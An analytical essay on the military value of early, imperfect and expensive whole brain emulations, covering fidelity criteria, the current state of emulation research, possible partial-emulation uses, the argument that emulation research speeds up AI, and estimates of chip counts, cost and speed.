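# The military usefulness of early, imperfect and costly brain emulations

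## What is a brain emulation, and why would the first ones be imperfect?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Science fiction usually calls the idea uploading. To make one, researchers would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to show the connections between its cells, turn the scan into software and run it. If this worked on a human, the emulation ought to have that person's memories, skills and temperament. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or any animal's brain to a standard that specialists accept.

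The first brain emulations may lack the properties that most writing on emulation and power assumes. That writing describes a mature technology, in which emulations think faster than people, cost little to run and can be copied without limit, so that one good weapons engineer could become a million. A state that developed such emulations first would have an enormous lead, but the military value of early emulations is a separate question.

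### Emulation and simulation

The standard definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that serves as the field's roadmap. While a simulation mimics only a system's outward results, an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of description.

They also define the difference formally. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, whenever it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

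Taken strictly, this standard is too much to ask of any brain model, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated officer would then need to say only something the original might have said on a given morning, not exactly what the original would have said.

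*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters to a military, which would want an emulated specialist largely for situations that nobody has written down.

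*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the short web version of the same survey, lists minimum requirements for an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the connections, a diversity of cell types, and activity on the timescale of real nerve signals. Meeting them doesn't show how closely a model resembles the brain, so a model can count as an emulation and still be a bad one.

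### Neurons, synapses and update rules

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. One neuron influences another at a synapse, a junction where the sending cell usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with use. Learning and new memories depend on lasting changes, called plasticity. Other chemicals, such as dopamine, act over wider areas and change how whole circuits respond.

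Update rules specify how neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. One of the simplest is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, in which a neuron adds up its incoming signals while the total slowly drains away. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed rules track the flow of charged particles through each part of the cell. An emulation with good rules for firing but none for plasticity, the lasting change of synapses with experience, would at best resemble a person who can draw on old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

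Sandberg and Bostrom base the project of brain emulation on the hypothesis that nobody has to understand the brain as a system. A complete database of its parts and correct rules for updating them should be enough, and thought should emerge when the computer applies the rules. This makes emulation conceivable with today's limited neuroscience, but a team that built a mind without understanding it would have little idea how to repair it if it came out wrong.

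### Scanning, translating, running

The work has three steps. For the scan, a laboratory fixes a dead brain chemically, cuts it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photographs each section, normally with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide or less, so the experts Sandberg and Bostrom gathered in Oxford in 2007 settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopy shows shape very well but chemistry poorly, so it gives little information about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts.

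In the next stage, translation, software aligns the images, traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the numbers used in the update rules. People then correct the tracing errors, which is slow work in mammalian tissue. Finally, a computer runs the model with a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. The amount of computing needed depends heavily on the model's level of detail.

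### The field at the end of 2026

The animal with the longest record is *C. elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Nearly forty years later, when Zanichelli and colleagues finished their survey in September 2025, the most advanced worm model was BAAIWorm. It links 136 detailed model neurons to simulated muscles and surroundings, and reproduces the zigzag crawl of a worm following a chemical trail. Living worms also learn which smells go with food, but BAAIWorm covers only the crawl. Learning remains a future goal for OpenWorm, the older community project on which BAAIWorm builds.

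Fruit flies are now the main example of brain mapping. The FlyWire project mapped a female fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, with 33 person-years of human proofreading. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and their collaborators published a map of a male fly's complete brain and central nervous system, which contains about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

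In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a running model with integrate-and-fire neurons. They fitted only one number, a scaling factor common to every synapse, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the known response in a neuron that moves the mouthparts. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone explains a lot of brain function. But the model's neurons don't fire unless stimulated, and it omits direct electrical junctions between cells and most of the diffuse chemical signalling.

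The startup Eon Systems then connected this brain to a virtual body. A video in March 2026 showed the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom off dust and eating, and the company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fly. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team set the links between those neurons and movement by hand. Controllers trained in advance produced the walking movements. The visual activity had little effect on behaviour, and plasticity, learning and hormonal changes were largely missing.

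Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from a group that itself promotes brain emulation, makes the sharper criticism. With a body this capable, even a random signal generator in place of the brain could produce something that looks like fly behaviour. The foundation wants builders to show that the model's internal activity matches a real fly's, and that an upload carries the memories of the individual it came from. On the main point the foundation is right, and Eon Systems concedes most of it. Any military that buys an emulation would face the same trap, since good supporting software can make a broken brain look competent in a demonstration. (Shiu worked on the Eon fly, co-wrote the 2025 survey and holds equity in the company, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose. The survey is nonetheless frank about the fly model's limits.)

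Mammals are much further off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest densely reconstructed piece that Zanichelli and colleagues found was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons. Proofreaders had checked only a small part of it. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues also foresee no way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Anyone emulating a mouse would therefore have to infer what its cells do from how they look, which nobody can yet do reliably.

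Researchers have mapped a fragment of human brain of about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When the map was released, 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells had been fully proofread. Researchers have also run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion in one case, but without a synapse-level map, the connections in them are not copied from any actual person's brain. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that scientists plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, and that the project's feasibility is in doubt. Even if it succeeds, a model trained to match data is a simulation rather than an emulation unless its inner workings also match those of a particular brain.

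### Why the first version would probably be poor

Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to need finer modelling than later ones, because at first nobody would know from experience which details are safe to leave out. Most of their workshop's participants guessed that a model of spiking cells, perhaps with some of the chemistry inside them, would be enough. Two thought that the first emulations might have to include individual protein complexes, which mature ones could leave out. Finer modelling takes more computing, so including every detail that might matter makes an emulation slow and expensive, but leaving details out risks producing a damaged mind.

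Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question of which biological details are necessary central and unresolved. Their candidates include electrical junctions, specific proteins, supporting cells and diffuse chemical signals. They describe an experiment that shows why a wiring diagram may mislead. Researchers switched on neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. The fly results suggest that wiring can be a good guide, but they concern feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes and much simpler than planning an operation or designing a missile.

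Testing may not catch the errors. Quite different settings of a neural model can produce similar overall activity, so a model can match the available data without having the right mechanism. An emulation could pass every test its makers devised and then go wrong on an unfamiliar problem.

Destructive scanning makes these problems worse, because once the laboratory has sliced the brain, nobody can go back to measure a property that the microscope missed, or ask the original person the same question and compare answers. Recordings made during life would help only a little. In one set of operations, surgeons recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. The makers could use the person's writings, test results and colleagues to spot a changed manner or a missing memory, but not to locate the faulty synapses, and starting again would require another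 brain.

The first human emulations might be better than expected. Sandberg and Bostrom envisage emulating invertebrates, then mice, then larger mammals before humans, and builders could fix the faults exposed at each stage. If scanning turns out to be the last obstacle, computers may by then be cheap enough to run even a wasteful model at a good speed. These points make slowness and high cost less certain, but they give less reassurance about the mind itself. Tests on an emulated mouse could show that it remembers a maze, but they could not reveal a subtle loss of language, judgement or the will to go on living. Faults of that kind would probably show up first in a human emulation.

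### Four defects and three grades of value

Slowness is one of the four defects that matter most for military use. An emulation running at half speed takes two hours by the clock to live through one subjective hour, meaning an hour as the emulated mind experiences it. A simulation of a human-scale cerebellum (the part of the brain that coordinates movement) on Japan's K supercomputer ran 578 times slower than real time. At that speed, an eight-hour working day would take more than six months.

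An emulation that runs at normal speed may still need a machine far more expensive than a human with the same skills. The mind may also be damaged, with failing memory, poor reasoning or unstable moods. Copying may be unreliable too, even though software normally copies perfectly, because an emulation might run on special hardware whose exact state nobody can read out, or might become unstable whenever someone restarts it from a saved state. Its owner would then have one irreplaceable specialist instead of a workforce. An emulation may have only some of these defects, and one that is sane but very slow poses different problems from one that is fast but confused.

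An imperfect emulation could be judged as a useful tool or as a strategic asset. A useful tool does some task well enough to justify its price. A partial emulation, meaning a working emulation of one part of a nervous system such as the retina, might meet that standard by improving a targeting camera, even if no one had emulated a person. A strategic asset changes what a state can achieve against a capable rival, or how that rival must plan. Missile submarines are strategic assets because an enemy considering a first strike has to plan for retaliation from the ones it cannot find.

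A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and very little in history has come close. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A few slow and costly emulations would be unlikely to give an advantage that large, but they could still be a strategic asset.

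## At what level of fidelity does an emulation become militarily useful?

Roughly speaking, an emulation of a person becomes useful once it can do somebody's job. But jobs differ a lot in what they demand, and a military could get some value from much less than a working person.

Sandberg and Bostrom give one scale for what an emulation achieves (success criteria) and another for how finely its builders model the brain (levels of detail). Both scales run from 1 to 6, so they are easy to confuse. An emulation that meets criterion 5 has a particular person's memories, while a model at level 5 tracks voltages and currents inside cells.

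### The two scales

The success criteria form a ladder:

| Criterion | Name | What the builders have |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined into a map of the brain's components |
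| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning ability |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, with most of that person's memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Something that can fill a particular role, such as a normally human job, and win acceptance in it |
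| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom treat criteria 1a to 2 as milestones short of emulation. They set aside 6a, 6b and 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test. This leaves a gap in assessing military use, because 6a is the first criterion that mentions work.

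The levels of detail run from coarse to fine. From level 4 onwards, each adds to the one before:

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
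| 4 | Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents within cells |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
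| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A coarse model requires more theory than a fine one, because somebody has to know what a brain region does before replacing it with a module, but a fine model requires far more data and computing. The level of detail matters militarily only because it affects the price and because an emulation that is too coarse may not meet the criterion its buyer needs.

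### How much detail is enough?

Brain emulation depends on an assumption called scale separation, which is that events at a small scale barely affect behaviour at a larger one, except through a few summary quantities. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its ones and zeros without following the electric currents, and physicists can describe a laser beam without tracking each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Their small eddies keep altering the large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small eddies too.

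Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between atoms and whole regions, the brain has at least one cut-off, a level below which a simpler model can replace the details. It might lie at the synapse, in which case builders could replace the synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for how strongly it passes on signals and how that strength changes. It might lie lower, where builders could model concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. If the brain has no cut-off, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which is some reason for worry because it shows that small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour.

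Scale separation also links a model's level of detail to the success criteria it can meet. If a cut-off exists at level 5, a complete brain database at that level should be enough to meet one or more of the higher criteria, but might not be enough for all of them. A model could be detailed enough to produce a generic human but too coarse to produce a particular person, and a military would usually want a particular person.

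In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the guesses came out at levels 4 to 6 on this scale. The two participants who suspected that protein complexes would matter had at first thought of levels 8 and 9, and two others were more optimistic about coarser models. John Fiala, who introduced the scale there, thought that capturing what makes one brain different from another would take at least level 4, while others put the minimum at level 5. Fiala thought that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or finer.

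Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals to find out which details are essential to an emulation. Researchers would measure wiring, activity and chemistry together in each individual worm, fish or fly, then use the data to build and study very detailed models.

The answer may also depend on how long the emulation has to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, separates the brain's moment-to-moment signalling from the slower rules by which it changes. The signalling seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. The slower rules look much more delicate. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. If the memo is right, level 4 might be enough for a minute's conversation, while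 a month's work needs level 6 or 7. But the evidence for robustness is weaker than it looks, because losing one piece of brain is a different kind of damage from having every synapse slightly wrong.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop and had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, raised a more basic objection in a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser. He said those involved mostly agree that the 2008 report was not a true roadmap, because it laid out no concrete, feasible plan for emulation. It dealt almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs.

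An engineer doing this treats a component as a black box. The engineer decides which signals matter, records them, and fits a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Koene's example of success is a prosthetic hippocampus developed by Ted Berger (the hippocampus is essential for forming new memories). Berger's group used a Volterra expansion, which in its simplest form is

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i) x(t−i) + Σ Σ k₂(i,j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

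Here x is the incoming signal and y is the outgoing one. The first sum applies a weight to each recent input, the second to each pair of inputs, and later terms to larger groups. Fitting the model means finding the weights k from recordings. Koene wants to divide the brain into pieces small enough to model this way and then join them.

The objection is largely fair. The roadmap does list "demonstration of function deduction" as a milestone and calls for test cases where biologists already know the right answer, but it doesn't explain how to deduce function. Zanichelli and colleagues come close to Koene's position when they call for experiments that stimulate neurons and record what follows.

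Under Koene's approach, builders must decide what they would accept as a satisfactory emulation before they choose which signals to reproduce. Koene gave a "yes-ish" answer on scale separation and expects most of the brain to be modelled at one level, with some places or moments modelled more finely. A buyer might therefore need a different amount of detail for an emulated pilot than for an emulated cryptographer.

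### What a military would have at each criterion

At criteria 1 and 2 a military would have data, and an intelligence agency has already paid for some. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, dedicated $100 million to mapping and studying one cubic millimetre of brain. According to IARPA's *MICrONS* programme page, the programme aimed to close the gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. IARPA's programme summary, *MICrONS* (2022), mentions recognising objects in imagery from sparse data. The programme produced the map of mouse visual cortex, with its 523 million synapses.

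A brain database can attract funding from intelligence agencies even if it covers only a fragment of a mouse brain. This one probably did not improve image analysis enough to justify the funding. According to the 2026 memo, neuroscience has contributed almost nothing to AI progress in the past five years.

A complete scan of a human specialist would in principle contain much of what the person knew, but nobody knows how to read memories from a static map of a brain. A state might still scan a dying weapons designer and wait for the rest of the technology to be developed. The risk is that the scan may lack some molecular marker that the emulation needs.

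Criterion 3 gives a running model that sleeps and wakes like a brain but need not do anything useful. Claims to have met it are also the most prone to exaggeration. When IBM announced a "cat brain" simulation, Henry Markram, who led a competing project, accused IBM's researchers of fakery. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* observes that this cast doubt on Markram's own work too, since anybody can run many equations and call the result brain-like. Criterion 3 is stricter, because the activity has to come from an accurate brain database.

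An emulation that met criterion 3 would be a research instrument. Military doctors might use it to study sleep loss or concussion, or to screen drugs before trying them on soldiers. Its uses would depend on its level of detail. Nerve agents work by blocking the enzyme that breaks down a neurotransmitter, so doctors could not test an antidote on a level 4 model, which has no chemistry, but might be able to on a level 6 model.

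An emulation at criterion 4 is a generic human who can learn. It can presumably talk and reason, but it has no specialist skills. Armed forces can already hire recruits like this for far less than the computing would cost. The emulation's value would come from training it and perhaps saving and copying the trained version. But training a missile engineer takes years of subjective time, and the owner would pay for computing throughout.

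An emulation that meets criterion 5 keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, which removes most of that delay and makes it far more attractive. But it can be more like the original than like anybody else and still be a poor likeness. It can also keep most of the original's memories and lose the ones the military needs. For example, an emulation of an engineer who designs quiet submarines could keep the engineer's family memories but lose the knowledge of propellers.

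The roadmap suggests training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still responds as trained. A military could similarly have the specialist solve a set of problems before death and seal the answers to compare with the emulation's.

Criterion 6a is the first level at which the emulation does a job. It must perform the tasks and be accepted in the role by the people around it. A design team may accept a colleague who exists only as text on a screen, while soldiers may refuse orders from one. In the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell from the responses whether the original or the emulation was answering.

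Meeting criteria 6b and 6c would not increase an emulation's output. An emulation that behaves like a skilled codebreaker will break the same codes whether or not it has experiences or counts as the same person as the original. But beliefs about these questions could matter a great deal, starting before the scan, because the specialist must die for it or already be dead. Someone who expects to wake up as the emulation has a reason to volunteer that someone who expects only to be replaced lacks.

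An emulation should keep the original person's beliefs about whether emulation is survival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, and asked them whether emulation could be a genuine revival. One respondent answered that "identity is as identity does", and that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about surviving this way would stay enthusiastic. This is a good argument for recruiting people who believe they would survive as emulations. But some of them also believe that each copy immediately becomes a separate person, and that shutting it down kills that person. An emulation with that view might stop cooperating the first time its operators shut down a copy.

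### Is 6a the threshold?

Criterion 6a is a sensible threshold for emulated people, but an emulation has to meet it separately for each job. Zanichelli and colleagues offer a better way to compare jobs. They separately rate how complex a model's behaviour is, how much of the personality it reproduces, whether it works in situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

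A trained analyst needs perhaps a minute to judge whether a satellite photograph shows a real tank or a decoy. An emulation with no lasting plasticity might manage this, since according to the 2026 memo it could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Its operators could then restart it for the next photograph. It could not follow a foreign commander's habits for six months or design a new warhead, because both tasks depend on remembering last week's work.

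Emulating only the brain may lose some physical skills, because part of what people learn about controlling their bodies is stored in the spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulated brain joined to a generic spinal cord might need months of subjective time to adapt, with its simulated body essentially paralysed until then. That would be a serious problem for an emulated pilot using a simulated or robotic body, but much less so for an analyst who communicates in text. The problem looks avoidable, since the spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons and scanning and emulating it too would add negligible work.

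The ladder's order is not strict. A generic emulation that had learned a trade could meet criterion 6a without meeting criterion 5. A frozen emulation of an individual could have most of the person's memories, as criterion 5 requires, but fail criterion 4 because it cannot learn. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the relation between the highest criteria and the ones below is not obvious.

The frozen individual is the clearest exception to the 6a rule. It could hold only the briefest of jobs, but it might still remember where a tunnel runs or why an old design failed, and an intelligence service might value one such answer more than years of ordinary work. An emulation that meets 6a for a particular job gives a military a worker, but emulations may become useful well before they reach that level.

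### Partial and animal emulations

Much of the earlier value might come from emulations of less than a whole person. As the roadmap defines it, a partial emulation has to come from a scan of an actual brain, but it can cover as little as an invertebrate's nerve cluster or a circuit in the visual cortex. A military would use it as a component and judge it by its outputs, speed, weight and power consumption.

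An emulated retina is an obvious candidate for signal processing. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend the retina as an early target because it is accessible, fairly well understood and not too complex. By 2008, neuroscientists had also built fairly realistic models of the lamprey's swimming circuits, and a similar model might control an underwater vehicle.

Berger's hippocampal prosthesis is the closest to a working example, although it is strictly a simulation because it reproduces only the outputs of a piece of brain. The distinction may not matter to a buyer of components, but it becomes important when a component receives inputs that were not in the data used to fit it, which would be common on a battlefield.

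Whole-animal emulations might control small machines. A single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so computing power is not an obstacle. An emulated insect that learned landmarks and flew between them could guide a drone when satellite navigation failed. Current fly models cannot learn, so they are far from being able to do this. An emulated insect would also have to beat ordinary autopilots, which engineers can inspect and modify.

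The case is weaker for larger animals. Armies use dogs to find explosives, but an emulated dog would still need an artificial nose as good as a real one, and a conventional classifier might be enough if such a nose existed. The main military value of an emulated mouse or monkey would probably be to show the state that built it, and any rival that found out, that human emulation was feasible.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article to the 2025 survey, describes another use for emulations, which is to discover the computational solutions that evolution has found so that engineers can use them elsewhere. IARPA hoped for this too. It suggests that a partial emulation might be worth less than the method engineers extract from it.

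### Would AI developers benefit first?

Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that partial success at emulation could help AI, for example if somebody could run the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a 2023 essay on mapping brain wiring, argues that anyone working towards emulation would necessarily come to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would then presumably build it before the emulation was ready.

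In 2026 opponents of emulation research developed the argument in more detail. A human emulation needs accurate wiring, cell types, signalling, chemistry and learning rules. Some of these are much harder to get than others, so builders will spend years with only some of them. An AI developer doesn't need a complete person, because a stretch of cortex that learns might be enough to produce a powerful system if it were enlarged many times and trained on large amounts of data.

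Where the builders of an emulation lack measurements, they will be tempted to use machine learning to adjust the model until it performs well, because finding something that works is easier than finding what the human brain does. If they did, the model would be more capable but less human, and they would have shown AI developers how to turn brain data into AI. Secrecy might not keep the method from spreading, since staff change jobs and even knowing that a method works is valuable. The builders could leave out the learning rules, but then they would have only a frozen emulation. On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, because it speeds up dangerous AI.

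One reply is that a brain map mostly records what an animal knows, whereas an AI developer would want to know how the animal learns. Neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on cortical circuits, so a larger map may add little that AI companies could use. This works as a defence of mapping, but less well as a defence of the whole project, because a full emulation has to include learning.

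A second reply is that running a piece of emulated cortex doesn't amount to understanding it, but AI developers could still train and enlarge it, as they routinely do with systems they don't understand. A working piece of emulated cortex might be as opaque as a language model, whose abilities engineers struggle to explain even though they can inspect every number inside it.

The 2026 memo estimates that a $100 million investment would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, which multiply to 0.21% of a year. The memo's high estimate is four days. That estimate raises neuroscience's share of AI progress to 10%, to allow for a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, or one expected year saved per decade.

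These figures are good evidence that a modest grant today would not speed up AI much, but weaker evidence about the effect of a large programme close to emulating a person. Opponents of the research can fairly answer that brain science has contributed little to AI because it has not yet got very far, and that a project close to success would give AI developers much more to use.

The argument seems right about the order of events but less convincing about their importance. Parts of a brain will almost certainly be emulated before a whole one is. These partial emulations would change AI only if the brain still had methods that AI lacked by then, and AI has been improving quickly with very little help from neuroscience. The most likely such method is perhaps learning from few examples, which attracted IARPA. If researchers found one, a state that had paid for an emulated strategist might get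 better AI software instead, and so might any rival that read its papers or hired its staff.

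## How much computing, money and time would an early emulation need?

An early human emulation would probably need 10,000 to 60,000 of the chips that AI companies use, at a cost of $20,000 to $120,000 an hour. Its makers would first have to spend at least a few billion dollars scanning a brain and learning the update rules. These figures are rough, mainly because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

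Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing an emulation would need ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail (an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition). The bottom of that range is now easy to reach, but the top would take more than 500 billion copies of El Capitan, a US supercomputer that does about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

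### Counting the operations

The most useful recent estimate comes from the 2026 memo, which builds on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. Most of the memo's arithmetic is in its appendices, which are rough and were largely written by the AI model Claude, so they need checking.

The memo starts from the more detailed of the survey's two cases, which is roughly level 5 on the roadmap's scale. Each neuron has five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels, and synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. The computer moves the whole brain forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. Updating one synapse takes about 8 operations a step, which is 80,000 a second. For the whole brain:

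170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A neuron needs about 3.45 million operations a second, far more than a synapse, but there are only 86 billion neurons. Together they add 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2%.

These totals fit the survey's summary, in which Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The synapse count is less certain. The survey's figure for the neocortex alone is about 164 trillion. If the whole brain has 1,000 trillion, the highest estimate, its synapses need about six times the computing and memory allowed for them in the memo.

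An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, does about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the calculation would take about 209,000 of them. Nvidia advertises much higher speeds, but those apply to multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, which makes up most of the work in AI models but little of it in brain models. Zanichelli and colleagues use the higher speeds to compare a human emulation with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, so their comparison makes emulation look easier than it is. Moving the data is even harder than the calculation, because reading every synapse from memory at every step would take about nine million H100s.

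Most of this work is unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so at almost every step no signal reaches a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one go how its state has changed since the last signal. Each update takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one signal a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

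The overall saving is smaller because the neurons still need updating at every step. The total falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, a factor of 44, and the memo uses 25 to allow for overheads. It also doubles the starting load to include long-term plasticity, which the survey left out, and halves the result by storing numbers less precisely. That leaves enough work for about 9,000 H100s. (The memo's own figure is 5,000, apparently because it counts the saving from lower precision twice.)

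A finer model of the neuron would undo much of this. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and event-driven updating of synapses would not reduce that. The emulation would then need over 200,000 chips. Early emulations are the most likely to need this much detail.

### Memory sets the size of the machine

A synapse that is doing nothing still has to be stored. The memo allows 32 bytes for each one, half of it for tracking plasticity, which comes to about 5 petabytes. Less precise numbers reduce this to 3.5 petabytes. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so memory alone calls for about 40,000 chips, several times what the processing needs. The memo reaches its lower figures by deleting the weakest synapses:

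| Case | Synapse data | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | $700 million |
| Delete some weak synapses | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million |
| Delete most weak synapses | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million |

Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after this kind of deletion, so 20,000 chips is optimistic as a central estimate. It is also rounded down, since 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 H100s. The memo says the plasticity data might need full precision, in which case a model with nothing deleted would need 4.5 petabytes and about 56,000 chips.

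Experience with real simulations also points to the high end. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a network of 230 million simple neurons on 1,024 graphics processors. They stored every synapse individually and fitted about 2.5 billion onto each 64-gigabyte processor. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 54,000 H100s. An early emulation therefore seems more likely to need 40,000 to 60,000 chips than 20,000.

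The prices are based on renting an H100 for $2 an hour. A secure military data centre would probably cost more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, draw up to 14 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling bring the total to perhaps 25 to 30 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 20,000 American homes.

A state could also use a supercomputer it already owns. El Capitan, which the United States built mainly for nuclear weapons research, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough in theory to hold one emulation with all its synapses. Supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million. A nuclear power could probably find the hardware for a single emulation if it were willing to interrupt other work.

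### How fast could it run?

The computer must finish simulating each time step before it starts the next, so extra chips help only by sharing the work within a step. At human speed, it has 100 microseconds to complete each 0.1-millisecond step, and at five times human speed it has 20. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. The chips must also exchange signals and synchronise before the next step. They have 9 microseconds left for this at five times human speed and none at ten times, so the memo puts the maximum at about five times human speed.

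That is probably too high, because the 11 microseconds cover only the neurons. If the full processing load needs 9,000 chips at human speed, 20,000 chips can run it at only about 2.2 times human speed. A state could pay for more chips, but at 100 times human speed each step would last one microsecond. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer made up of many separate computers, or nodes, a message takes slightly more than a microsecond to make a single hop between nodes.

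Synchronising may be easier than the memo assumes. Nerve signals take time to travel, and in the simulation by Feng and colleagues the delay averaged about 76 steps. Their program uses this delay to send many signals before they are due, while the chips keep calculating.

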